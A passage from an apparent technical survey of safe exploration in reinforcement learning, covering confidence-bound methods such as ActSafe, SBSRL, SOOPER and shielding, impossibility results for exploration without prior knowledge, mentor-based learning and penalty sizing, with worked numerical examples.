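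Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, use a variant that depends on the data the agent actually has:

β = B + √(ln det(I + K/η²) + 2 ln(D/δ)).

Here K contains the kernel values of the actual measurements rather than those of the most informative measurements possible. For the same B and kernel, this β is always smaller.

### Pessimism and the safe starting policy

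Write J(π, f) for the expected total cost of policy π under dynamics f, and Fₙ for the set of all dynamics within the confidence bound after n episodes. A pessimistic agent considers only policies for which

the maximum of J(π, f) over all f in Fₙ is at most d,

where d is the cost budget. If Fₙ contains f*, the true expected cost J(π, f*) cannot exceed this maximum, so it is within the budget too.

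Because the confidence bound covers all episodes at once, the failure probabilities do not add up across episodes. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every policy the agent runs meets the budget. In the remaining cases, the theorem does not limit how often or how badly the policies exceed it.

Before the agent has any data, the bound can be so wide that no policy qualifies. Each proof therefore assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe policy. *ActSafe* requires a nonempty set of policies whose true expected cost is within the budget. Vignola and colleagues require a policy whose cost stays at least Δ below the budget under every dynamics the prior model allows.

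For the braking car, the starting policy might be to creep towards the wall at walking pace. Its gentle stops supply data about the brakes at low speed. Through the kernel, these data are partly informative about slightly higher speeds too, so the bound tightens there and more policies become acceptable. The agent can then collect data at those speeds, and the set of acceptable policies grows from the first one.

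### Bounds on every state

The earliest of these methods, from *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) by Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, defines safety as stability and uses a Lyapunov function. This function is zero at an equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, like the energy of a ball settling in a bowl. If the function falls from every state in the region where its value is below some level, under all dynamics within the confidence bound, the system can never leave that region. The agent can then explore inside the region and enlarge it as the model improves.

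Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method is limited in practice because it requires someone to reset the system at every time step and divides the state space into a grid to compute the safe region.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) instead plans from the current state, extending the method of *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018). For each future step, the planner computes a region that contains the true state with high probability. Every region must satisfy the constraints, and the last must lie in a terminal set. If the planner later finds no new plan, the system can finish the old one, so the induction argument for filters also applies to learned dynamics. Koller and colleagues tested the method by safely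 exploring the dynamics of an inverted pendulum and learning a cart-pole task. They do not prove that the agent eventually performs well, and *ActSafe* notes that such planning takes a lot of computation to run in real time.

Prajapat and colleagues also prove that their agent performs well. It learns from one continuous run, without resets, starting in a known safe set. Some controller can keep the agent in this set under all plausible dynamics. Every plan must satisfy the constraints and return to the set under all plausible dynamics. The plan must also, under at least one of these dynamics, visit an input where the model is still uncertain.

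The agent gains information whether or not it reaches the uncertain input it planned to visit. If the real trajectory follows the plan, the agent reaches that input and measures it. If the trajectory departs from the plan by more than noise and small model errors can explain, the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the way, and the agent has collected data there. With probability at least 1 − δ, all states and inputs satisfy the constraints at all times. The algorithm also finishes within a finite number of model updates, with a policy close to the best it could have reached safely. The proof requires bounded noise, and the achievable precision depends on that bound.

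The practical version of the algorithm, SageDynX, was tested in simulation on a racing car with four state variables and a drone with six, using ten random seeds for each. The drone had to trace a heart shape despite aerodynamic disturbances. SageDynX's cumulative shortfall against an agent that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored first and pursued the task afterwards. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average.

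*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) applies confidence bounds to a backup-based filter. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by N steps of a linear backup controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid of likely states instead of a single state. The filter accepts the action if all the ellipsoids avoid unsafe states and the last one lies inside a set that the system never leaves under the backup controller.

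Each check may be wrong with a small probability, and these probabilities add up over the steps. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, all 1,000 steps of an episode are safe with probability at least 90%. The theorem therefore bounds the probability of any failure, not just the expected cost.

Two details weaken the guarantee. First, the filter approximates each predicted distribution by a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, and the theorem assumes that the difference is negligible. Goodall found roughly Gaussian predictions in most of the test environments, but smooth dynamics do not ensure that predictions are Gaussian. Second, the ellipsoids are somewhat too small because their radius comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid with the radius chosen for a tolerance of 0.00001 contains about 99.9% of the probability rather than the intended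 99.999%.

The Gaussian approximation makes each check fast. The alternative is to simulate random trajectories, and a formula that Goodall quotes shows how many this would take. To certify a tolerance of 0.00001 with 99% confidence, the filter would need about 460,000 simulations before every action. (The paper gives 46,000, apparently a slip.)

The shielded agent had no failures at the end of training in any of the ten simulated tasks. In seven of the tasks, its return was the highest, or tied for highest, among the methods without failures. The agent did have violations early in training, because the Gaussian process was not yet calibrated. The theorem assumes a calibrated model, so it does not cover this period.

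The performance lost to caution varied widely. When the agent had to move a cart at a set speed while balancing a pole, its return was 31, compared with 152 for CPO, which failed in 2% of episodes. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, stayed upright for the whole episode and collected the full reward for doing so, but the filter overrode the learned policy at every step. Goodall attributes this to the quality of the linear backup controller and its small certified set.

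### Bounds on expected cost

ActSafe applies pessimism to a constrained MDP by certifying a policy as safe only if its worst-case expected cost is within the budget. In the first phase, the agent ignores the task reward and picks the certified policy whose trajectories pass through the inputs where the model is most uncertain. As the uncertainty falls, the worst-case costs of other policies fall too, and the agent can certify more of them. In the second phase, the agent maximises reward over this larger set of certified policies. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data needed to certify the best policy.

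The theorem in *ActSafe* guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every policy run during learning has an expected cost within the budget. After enough exploration, the final policy is also within a chosen distance ε of the best one that safe exploration can reach. The number of exploration episodes sufficient for this grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

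The SOOPER algorithm of Wendl and colleagues uses its safe starting policy, called the prior policy, throughout learning. The prior policy may be slow or clumsy, but it must meet the budget under all dynamics the initial model allows. At each step, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy. The agent takes the action if the sum is below the budget, and otherwise the prior policy takes over. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 3, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 1.5 but not one with an estimate of 2.5.

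To avoid searching for the worst plausible dynamics, SOOPER simulates the average model and adds a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain. The penalty is σₙ, combined over all state variables, times

C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √D) · β/η,

where γ is now the discount factor and C is the larger of the highest cost per step and the highest kernel value. With γ = 0.99, C = 1, four state variables, β = 7.5 and noise of 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000. A standard deviation of only 0.0001 then adds 2.2 to the cost of every step, so an agent using this value would rely on the prior policy until its model was extremely accurate.

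The agent improves its policy in imagined rollouts that end wherever the prior policy would take over. At that point, the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's remaining return. It therefore learns to avoid triggering a takeover whenever it can safely get a higher return by itself.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that the total return lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. The theorem in *ActSafe* limits only the loss of the final policy, so the agent may perform badly while it explores.

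### SBSRL: sampling the plausible dynamics

The set Fₙ contains infinitely many functions, so no program can check a policy against all of them. Implementations approximate the maximum, and Vignola and colleagues object that heuristic approximations give up the original guarantee. Their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), uses a finite number of random functions and comes with a proof for this simpler problem. It works as follows:

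1. Before learning, draw M functions at random from the Gaussian process. Each is a complete candidate for the dynamics.
2. At the start of each episode, clip every function to the current confidence bounds.
3. Choose the policy with the highest return under the average model, among those whose expected cost is at most d − Δ_ζ under each of the M functions and whose trajectories are uncertain enough to be informative.
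4. Run the policy for one episode and update the Gaussian process.
5. When no safe policy is informative enough, drop that requirement and return the best safe policy.

The proof requires at least one of the M functions to be within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics in every state variable and at every input. The agent cannot tell which function that is, so it imposes the constraint on all of them.

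If a sampled function is close to the true one, clipping it to the confidence interval keeps it close. Suppose the interval for the car's deceleration is 4.6 to 5.0 m/s² and a sampled function gives 5.3. Clipping changes that value to 5.0, which must be closer to the true deceleration as long as the truth lies inside the interval. Clipping also makes the agent less cautious over time because it removes extreme possibilities that the data have ruled out.

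The margin Δ_ζ allows for the remaining difference between the closest function and the truth. Its size comes from a result known as a simulation lemma, which limits how much a policy's expected cost can differ between two models. For dynamics f and f′ and a maximum cost of C per step,

|J(π, f) − J(π, f′)| ≤ TC · E[sum over the T steps of ‖f − f′‖/η].

The proof replaces f′ with f one step at a time. Each replacement shifts the mean of the next state's Gaussian distribution by ‖f − f′‖ but leaves its width η unchanged. The remaining cost lies between 0 and TC, so its expected value changes by at most TC‖f − f′‖/η. Summing these changes over T steps gives the lemma.

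If the two models differ by at most ζ in each of D state variables, the distance between their predictions is at most ζ√D. The costs therefore differ by at most

Δ_ζ = ζ√D · T²C/η.

The true expected cost is at most the cost under the close sampled function plus Δ_ζ. The algorithm keeps the cost under that function at or below d − Δ_ζ, so the true expected cost is at most d. This safety theorem holds for every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The confidence bounds fail with probability at most δ, and the probability that no sampled function is close enough is also at most δ.

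The safety constraint also always allows at least one policy while the confidence bounds hold. Every clipped function stays within the range that the prior model allows, and the starting policy stays Δ below the budget throughout that range. The starting policy therefore satisfies the constraint as long as Δ_ζ is smaller than Δ.

### What the formulas require

With a horizon of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1, four state variables and noise of 0.1, the factor √D · T²C/η is 200,000. To keep the margin at 1, one sampled function must be within 0.000005 of the truth everywhere. The horizon contributes most because it is squared. With ten steps instead of 100, an error of 0.0005 would be small enough. Less noise makes the requirement stricter, because two narrow bell curves overlap less than two wide ones whose centers are the same distance apart.

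The number of functions needed to find one this close is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), where p = exp(−D(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

Here p is a lower bound on the chance that one random function is close enough, so the chance that none of the M functions is close enough is at most (1 − p)ᴹ. The small-ball exponent φ(ζ) measures how rarely a random function from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of the prior model at every input. The term B²/2 accounts for the difference between the true dynamics and the prior model. D multiplies both terms because the same sampled function must be close in every state variable.

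With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and an illustrative small-ball exponent of 3, the required number grows as follows.

| State variables | Required functions |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 443 |
| 2 | about 66,000 |
| 3 | about 9.8 million |
| 4 | about 1.45 billion |

An exponent of 3 is far too low for the precision in the first calculation. If the prior variance is 1, the chance that a random function is within 0.000005 of the prior model at even a single input is about 0.000004, so the exponent is at least 12.4. Four state variables would require more than 10²⁵ functions. A larger ζ reduces the number of functions required but increases the margin, which must stay below the slack Δ of the starting policy.

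Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a conservative worst-case bound and find that far fewer functions suffice in practice. They used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments. Fewer probably suffice because it is enough for safety if one function predicts a cost at least as high as the true one for the chosen policy, even if no function is close to the truth everywhere.

### When SBSRL stops exploring

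The second theorem in SBSRL concerns performance. For each policy, the algorithm adds up the model's standard deviation along a predicted trajectory, and it requires the total to be at least

εη/(2GTβₙ),

where ε is the acceptable loss of return and G is the larger of the maximum reward and maximum cost per step. With ε = 1, G = 1 and β = 7.5, and the other values as before, this threshold is about 0.00007 for a whole episode. When no safe policy exceeds it, the simulation lemma implies that the model predicts the return of every safe policy to within ε/2. Picking the policy with the best predicted return then loses at most ε.

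The theorem guarantees that this happens after a finite number of episodes, which grows with the cube of the information gain and with 1/ε². It compares the result only with policies that stay under the budget by some margin and that the agent can reach from a starting policy through a continuous series of such policies. For example, an agent driving a car may have a safe route to the left of an obstacle when there is a faster one to the right. If all the policies in between steer into the obstacle, the agent may never find the faster route by safe steps.

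SBSRL requires exploration instead of adding a bonus for it to the reward, so the requirement changes nothing if the policy with the highest return is already informative enough. On a task where a motor must swing a pendulum upright, SBSRL reached a good policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five episodes before pursuing the reward. For these runs, Vignola and colleagues treated the threshold as a tunable setting and kept it fixed, because the theoretical value is hard to estimate.

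### Simulated tests with and without pessimism

Vignola and colleagues tested the value of pessimism by removing it and imposing the constraint only on the average model. They used two tasks, with five random seeds each. In the pendulum task, the cost was the pendulum's speed added up over the episode. In the other, a cart had to swing a pole upright, and the cost was the cart's distance from the centre. SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and achieved nearly optimal returns. With the constraint only on the average model, the agent exceeded the budget in both tasks.

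*ActSafe* reports the same pattern from ten episodes of exploration on pendulum and cart-pole systems. The full algorithm incurred no safety cost during learning, but its caution led to a lower final return. Both an exploration method with no safety constraint and a version of ActSafe that planned with the average model incurred safety costs.

These failures occur because the best policy under a cost budget often uses the whole budget, so a plan based on the average model leaves no margin for error. If the model underestimates the cost even slightly, the real cost exceeds the limit. Model exploitation makes such underestimates more likely, because the search favours policies whose costs the model underestimates.

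The comparison supports pessimism but does not test the theorem in SBSRL. Besides using only 30 functions, the main experiments drew a fresh random error at every step of a simulated trajectory, which the proof does not cover. The planner also discouraged violations with a fixed penalty instead of ruling them out. Vignola and colleagues therefore compared three ways of sampling on the same tasks. The version closest to the theorem, which drew complete functions once and then clipped them, had no observed violations, and neither did the version in the main experiments. A version that drew new functions after every episode exceeded the cart-pole task's budget of 1.5 by at most 0.025 on average across the seeds. Returns were similar for all three.

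### Neural networks in place of the Gaussian process

The computing time of an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Larger systems therefore need an approximation or a different model.

| Method | What the theorem bounds | Safe starting point | Model in the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Every state, through stability | A stabilising controller | No separate version |
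| Koller and colleagues | Every state | A terminal set with a safe controller | No separate version |
| Prajapat and colleagues | Every state and input, without resets | A safe set the agent can stay in | Gaussian process, with finitely many sampled functions |
| Recovery-based shielding | Probability of any unsafe state | A backup controller and its invariant set | Sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the data with a few representative points |
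| ActSafe | Expected cost in every episode | A set of safe policies | Ensemble of recurrent neural networks |
| SOOPER | Expected discounted cost in every episode | A safe prior policy | Ensemble of neural networks |
| SBSRL | Expected cost in every episode | A policy safe under every initially plausible model | Ensemble of five neural networks |

The neural-network versions are still pessimistic, but the proof no longer holds because ensembles lack a confidence bound. Vignola and colleagues state that their theorems do not apply to their neural-network version, which they describe as an empirical heuristic.

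SBSRL nevertheless stayed within the budget in every episode when tested on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task from five different starting models. Averaging the cost estimates over the five networks gave similar returns but did not consistently meet the budget. On the cart-pole task, using more than five networks increased the distance to the budget and slightly reduced the return.

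SOOPER also stayed within its budgets on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained on. Wendl and colleagues ran five seeds per task and estimated the cost from 128 trajectories at a time. SOOPER improved on the prior policy at least as much as any competing method that met the constraints. It also met the constraint while learning to swing up a pole from camera images. These tests measured undiscounted cost, whereas the theorem concerns discounted cost. Both teams also tested their algorithms on a remote-controlled car.

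ActSafe's larger version learned from images in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with ten random seeds. It violated the constraints substantially less than three other algorithms, although one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly higher returns while violating the constraints much more. In harder versions of the tasks, which rewarded the agent only at the goal, ActSafe exceeded the safety budget once.

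All three neural-network versions relied on earlier experience or a simulator. Because a network with random initial weights cannot predict what is safe, ActSafe first collected 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of all the data it used, without counting violations. SBSRL started from recorded data collected by a possibly unsafe policy. SOOPER's prior policies came from simulators with different dynamics or from recorded data, including two million recorded steps in one navigation task. The cost figures for the learning phase therefore exclude any failures during the initial data collection.

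## What safe exploration cannot do without prior knowledge

Every guarantee described so far depends on prior knowledge, such as a bound on the model's error, or a smoothness bound together with a safe starting policy. A better algorithm can reduce this requirement but not remove it. Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nothing then certifies any policy as safe.

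### Two worlds that differ in one action

Suppose a robot stands next to a lever it has never pulled. Pulling the lever destroys the robot in world A but earns it a reward of 1 per step forever in world B. Every other action earns 0.1 per step in both worlds.

Until the robot pulls the lever, its experience is the same in both worlds, so its learning algorithm has the same probability p of ever pulling the lever in each. The robot is destroyed with probability p in world A and misses the high reward with probability 1 − p in world B. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. An algorithm that is certain to be safe in world A has p = 0, so it is certain to keep earning only 0.1 per step in world B. A dynamics model does not help, because the data collected before the lever is pulled fit both worlds equally well.

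Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a similar problem "Heaven or Hell". They group the assumptions that avoid it under recoverable errors, prior knowledge and outside help. The lever argument fails if any of these premises is dropped:

- **The damage is permanent.** If someone repairs the robot after each failure, it can pull the lever and learn from the result. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes resets of this kind, or assumes that every state can be reached from every other. This makes learning possible but allows failures during training.
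- **Other experience reveals nothing about the lever.** If the dynamics are smooth, a slight pull may show what a full pull would do.
- **Nobody can tell the robot what the lever does.** A human supervisor might know.
- **The robot has to match the best policy in its world.** The theorems for Gaussian process models instead compare the agent with the best policy it can reach safely. By that standard, a robot that never pulls the lever has succeeded in both worlds.

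### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even the goal of eventually behaving optimally, however long that takes, is dangerous. The paper calls an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer program could describe, the gap between the best achievable future return and the agent's own shrinks to zero with probability 1. Both returns are measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap, a set of states it cannot leave, counts as optimal once it does as well as the trap allows.

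The theorem states that such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose access to it. Losing access means that, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's terms, incapacitated. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

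For any course of action, such as driving at the wall at full speed, the proof constructs an imaginary environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent has done this n times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent experiences before the nth attempt can rule this environment out. If the agent stopped after n − 1 attempts, it would miss the maximum reward there and would not be asymptotically optimal. Because n can be any number, the agent must keep repeating every computable course of action forever, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, this limit is about 0.7% after 500 attempts.

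A helicopter that someone has permanently grounded counts as incapacitated under the theorem, even if it has never crashed. The proof also requires the agent to treat every computable environment as possible, including one that rewards the hundredth crash. The proof does not apply if the designer can rule out such environments in advance.

An agent can also escape this problem by weighting environments by their probability and accepting that it may miss something. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown time and 1 afterwards, and the agent believes there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward has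 fallen to 1 in 103. The value of another attempt is then at most about 0.455, which is below 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. Its decision depends on the prior probabilities.

### The ability to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses prior probabilities to define safety as the ability to get home. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each possible version of the dynamics. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when the experiment is stopped at a random time, some return policy would bring the agent home with probability at least δ. This probability covers both randomness in the environment and uncertainty about the dynamics.

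Simpler definitions of safety fail. Forbidding dangerous states and actions is inadequate because the same action can be part of a safe plan or an unsafe one, depending on what follows and how often the agent repeats it. Requiring that a way home exist in every possible world is also inadequate, because the agent may not know which world it is in. If the way home is to the left in one world and to the right in another, and a wrong turn is irreversible, the agent may never get home.

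Planning with the average dynamics is also unsafe, because it treats epistemic uncertainty as if it were aleatoric. Suppose the only way back is through a door that is either always locked or always unlocked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so the agent has a 99.9% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being locked out, however often it tries.

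Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for the general problem is known or expected. They replace δ-safety with a stricter condition, which gives a problem that standard methods can solve. The stricter condition takes the probability of returning under the average dynamics and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If a move either always works or never works, and the agent assigns probability q to the first case, the penalty is 2q(1 − q), which is zero when the agent is certain and 0.5 when q is 0.5.

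The method also requires a belief that lets the agent use what it learns in one place to update what it expects elsewhere. If the agent's uncertainty about each action is independent of its uncertainty about the others, it is in the same position as the robot with the lever. In the experiments, the agent could observe the height of nearby terrain before driving onto it.

In a simulation on a map of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km, a rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them. An ordinary exploration method soon got it stuck in a crater. The safe method required the rover to be able to return with probability δ. With δ = 0.98, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain as the ordinary method, measured by the reduction in the uncertainty of its height map, and with δ = 0.70 about eleven times as much. A constraint of 0.98 based on the average dynamics did as badly as no constraint,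 and requiring certainty of return (δ = 1) left the rover unable to explore at all. The safety constraint improved exploration here because the rover got stuck without it, but the stated probabilities are only as good as the rover's prior belief about the terrain.

An exploring agent must check both that a state is safe and that it can return from it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested these requirements separately on a smaller area of Mars. A rover that checked only the safety of each state soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A rover that checked only for a way back treated the whole area as open to it, because nothing in the transition model prevented a return. The full method, which checked both, explored over 80% of the safely reachable area.

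### Asking for help

An agent can learn what an action does from a mentor who already knows, without anyone having to try it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask whether an agent can rely on a mentor at first and gradually become independent. At each of T steps, the agent either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

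Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can transfer advice between similar situations. If it uses the mentor's answer for situation x′ in situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Even with this assumption, they prove that any agent whose questions become rare has a worst-case regret approaching 1, which means the agent can be almost certain to fail even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

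Suppose the agent faces a million situations, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin flip determines which of two actions is perfectly safe. With L = 1, the risk of the other action rises from zero at the section's edges to 0.00005 in the middle. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns which action is safe in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. The average risk per mistake is only 0.000025, but with so many mistakes the agent's probability of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

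The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which for two actions is the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can produce every combination of actions. Rules of the form "brake if the wall is closer than some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, whereas the coin-flip policies have a VC dimension of 10,000. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in any small region, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question approach zero as T grows. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the threshold rules do not meet.

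The algorithm combines a standard learner, which predicts the mentor's answer, with a test for unfamiliar situations. The agent takes the predicted action if the mentor has already recommended it in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The learner makes few mistakes, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one.

This 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions have irreversible effects. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, even with infinitely many states and no resets. The average reward the agent loses per step compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks the mentor questions.

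However, an agent may take a very long time to become independent. When the goal is to avoid catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate at which the agent asks questions falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Reducing the bound tenfold requires a run 10,000 times as long with one dimension and ten billion times as long with four. The agent may need fewer questions in practice than the bound allows.

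Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking. This guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can be reckless too. Mentee is also an idealised agent that reasons about all computable environments, which no real computer can do exactly.

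### Guarantees in finite problems

With finitely many states and actions, an agent can keep separate statistics for every action in every state. *DOPE* (2021) introduces an algorithm for constrained MDPs that starts from a known safe policy. The agent runs this policy for a calculated number of episodes, until it has enough data to certify other policies as safe. It then chooses policies using optimistic estimates of the dynamics and the objective but pessimistic estimates of the constraint cost. The safety proof covers every episode.

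A budget on expected cost lets an agent try unknown actions even without a smoothness assumption. Suppose each failure costs 1 and ends the episode, the budget is 0.05, and the known policy has an expected cost of 0.02. The agent can pull an unknown lever in 3% of episodes and stay within the budget even if the lever always causes a failure. Over 1,000 episodes, it would pull the lever about 30 times. This is acceptable only if each episode starts with a working robot and the designer can tolerate those failures.

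*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) proves a stronger result for a narrower problem, in which the agent knows exactly where each action leads but not how safe or rewarding each state is. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state that its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, visits during the whole run is safe. The algorithm needs a set of states known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L for the safety and reward functions.

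The agent certifies a new state if that state would meet the safety threshold even if safety declined at the maximum rate L from a nearby certified state. With L = 0.08, the agent can use a state that exceeds the threshold by at least 0.2 to certify others up to 2.5 grid cells away. The agent must also be able to reach the new state and return from it through certified states.

The algorithm estimates safety from a weighted average of nearby measurements instead of a Gaussian process. The time for each update does not grow with the amount of data, but averaging over neighbours introduces an error that more data cannot remove. With the settings from Murali and colleagues' experiments (L = 0.08, an averaging radius of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99), the theorem guarantees only that the return is within slightly more than 16 of the best policy's return in the safe space. If rewards are at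 most 1, the highest possible return is 100.

On simulated Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations and finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, while a method based on Gaussian processes had one violation and took 10.73 seconds. One violation is too few to show a difference in safety. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified states, compared with 674 for the other method, but the 40 × 40 grid they describe has only 1,600 cells, so either the 1,979 count or the grid size must be wrong.

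### Where exploration stops

Even a provably safe agent may never find the best safe policy. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) analyse how far exploration can go when the dynamics are deterministic but unknown. The agent has a calibrated model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a collection of state–action pairs that the agent can use without ever leaving the zone or violating a constraint, whichever of the possible next states occurs.

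The zone grows as new data make the model more precise, as in the methods based on Gaussian processes. The process ends when neither the zone nor the model can improve further, which Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration. They prove that the zone can grow only if the agent learns something about actions outside it from data collected inside it. This requires some form of continuity, and they assume that the dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant L.

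Suppose an action takes the agent to a point 3 cm inside the edge of its zone. Taking the same action from 1 cm further along can change the result by at most L cm. With L = 2, the agent is sure to land inside the zone, so it can safely try the action and extend the zone. With L = 4, it might land outside, so it has to leave the action untried, even if the true result would be harmless.

Yang and colleagues measured this effect in a simple simulation of a moving object controlled by changing its velocity. The agent initially knew the exact dynamics only for states and actions near rest. The true Lipschitz constant was 1.73.

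| Assumed L | Radius of known states | Radius of known actions | Share of the true maximum zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 2 | 1 | 0.84% |
| 1.73 | 1 | 1 | 0.44% |
| 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.04% |

Raising L from 1.90 to 2.00 almost stopped exploration. The change was probably so abrupt because the grid was coarse. The initial model left each next state uncertain by up to 2 grid units, and with L = 2 a measurement at a neighbouring point leaves the same uncertainty.

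On a pendulum, the agent found 52% of the maximum zone, and raising L from 3 to 4 reduced this to 9%. The algorithm may cause part of the shortfall, because finding the most precise model consistent with the data is NP-hard and the implementation only approximates it.

Overestimating L reduces performance, but underestimating it can invalidate the safety proof. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and gradually lowering it, without going below the true value. Data from inside the zone can help estimate L, but they cannot rule out a sharper change outside the zone without a further assumption.

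Knowing L exactly would still not give the agent access to every safe region. The maximum zone can consist of separate parts, such as the safe routes on either side of an obstacle, and an agent that expands its zone outward from its boundary will probably remain in the part where it started. To explore another part, it would have to start again inside that part.

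## Simulation experiments: counting failures during training

Few learning problems come with the prior knowledge that the proofs require. For simulated walking robots and agents that see only camera images, researchers have mostly relied on experiments. They train several algorithms in the same simulator and count how often each one fails while it learns. They can also remove one component and train again to measure its contribution. Researchers developed most of the designs between 2020 and 2023, and a 2026 algorithm combines several of them.

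### How large a penalty has to be

SMBPO discourages failure with a penalty. Thomas and colleagues show that designers can calculate the right size of penalty from a safety requirement if the dynamics are deterministic. Ray and colleagues object to penalties on the grounds that designers cannot make this calculation. Thomas and colleagues model an unsafe state as one that the agent never leaves and where it receives a reward of −C at every step. C must be large enough for these penalties to outweigh any reward the agent could collect on the way to a failure.

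Suppose all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a fatal action leads to failure within H steps whatever the agent does next. At best, the agent then collects r_max for H steps and −C from then on. Its discounted total is

(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ) / (1 − γ).

An agent that acts safely earns at least r_min at every step, which adds up to r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is always better if the first total is smaller than the second. Solving for C gives

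C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.11 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100. For the braking car, which may be twenty steps from a crash it can no longer avoid, the threshold is 0.22. These small values are enough because the agent receives the penalty at every later step. With H = 10, the rewards before the crash add up to at most 9.56 after discounting, and an endless penalty of 0.106 per step, starting ten steps from now, cancels them. Discounting shrinks distant penalties, so the required C grows exponentially with H and reaches about 151 for H = 500.

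The calculation does not work when actions have random results. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action counts as irrecoverable if it leads to failure with probability at least p, and within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C divides by qγᴴ − p. They also note that q cannot be larger than p, which makes the divisor negative, and for rewards between 0 and 1 no penalty then satisfies their condition. The difficulty is inherent in the problem, because one action may have a failure probability just above p and another just below it, and no fixed penalty can make such a small difference outweigh every possible difference in reward.

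### Worst-case values in the theorem, averages in the code

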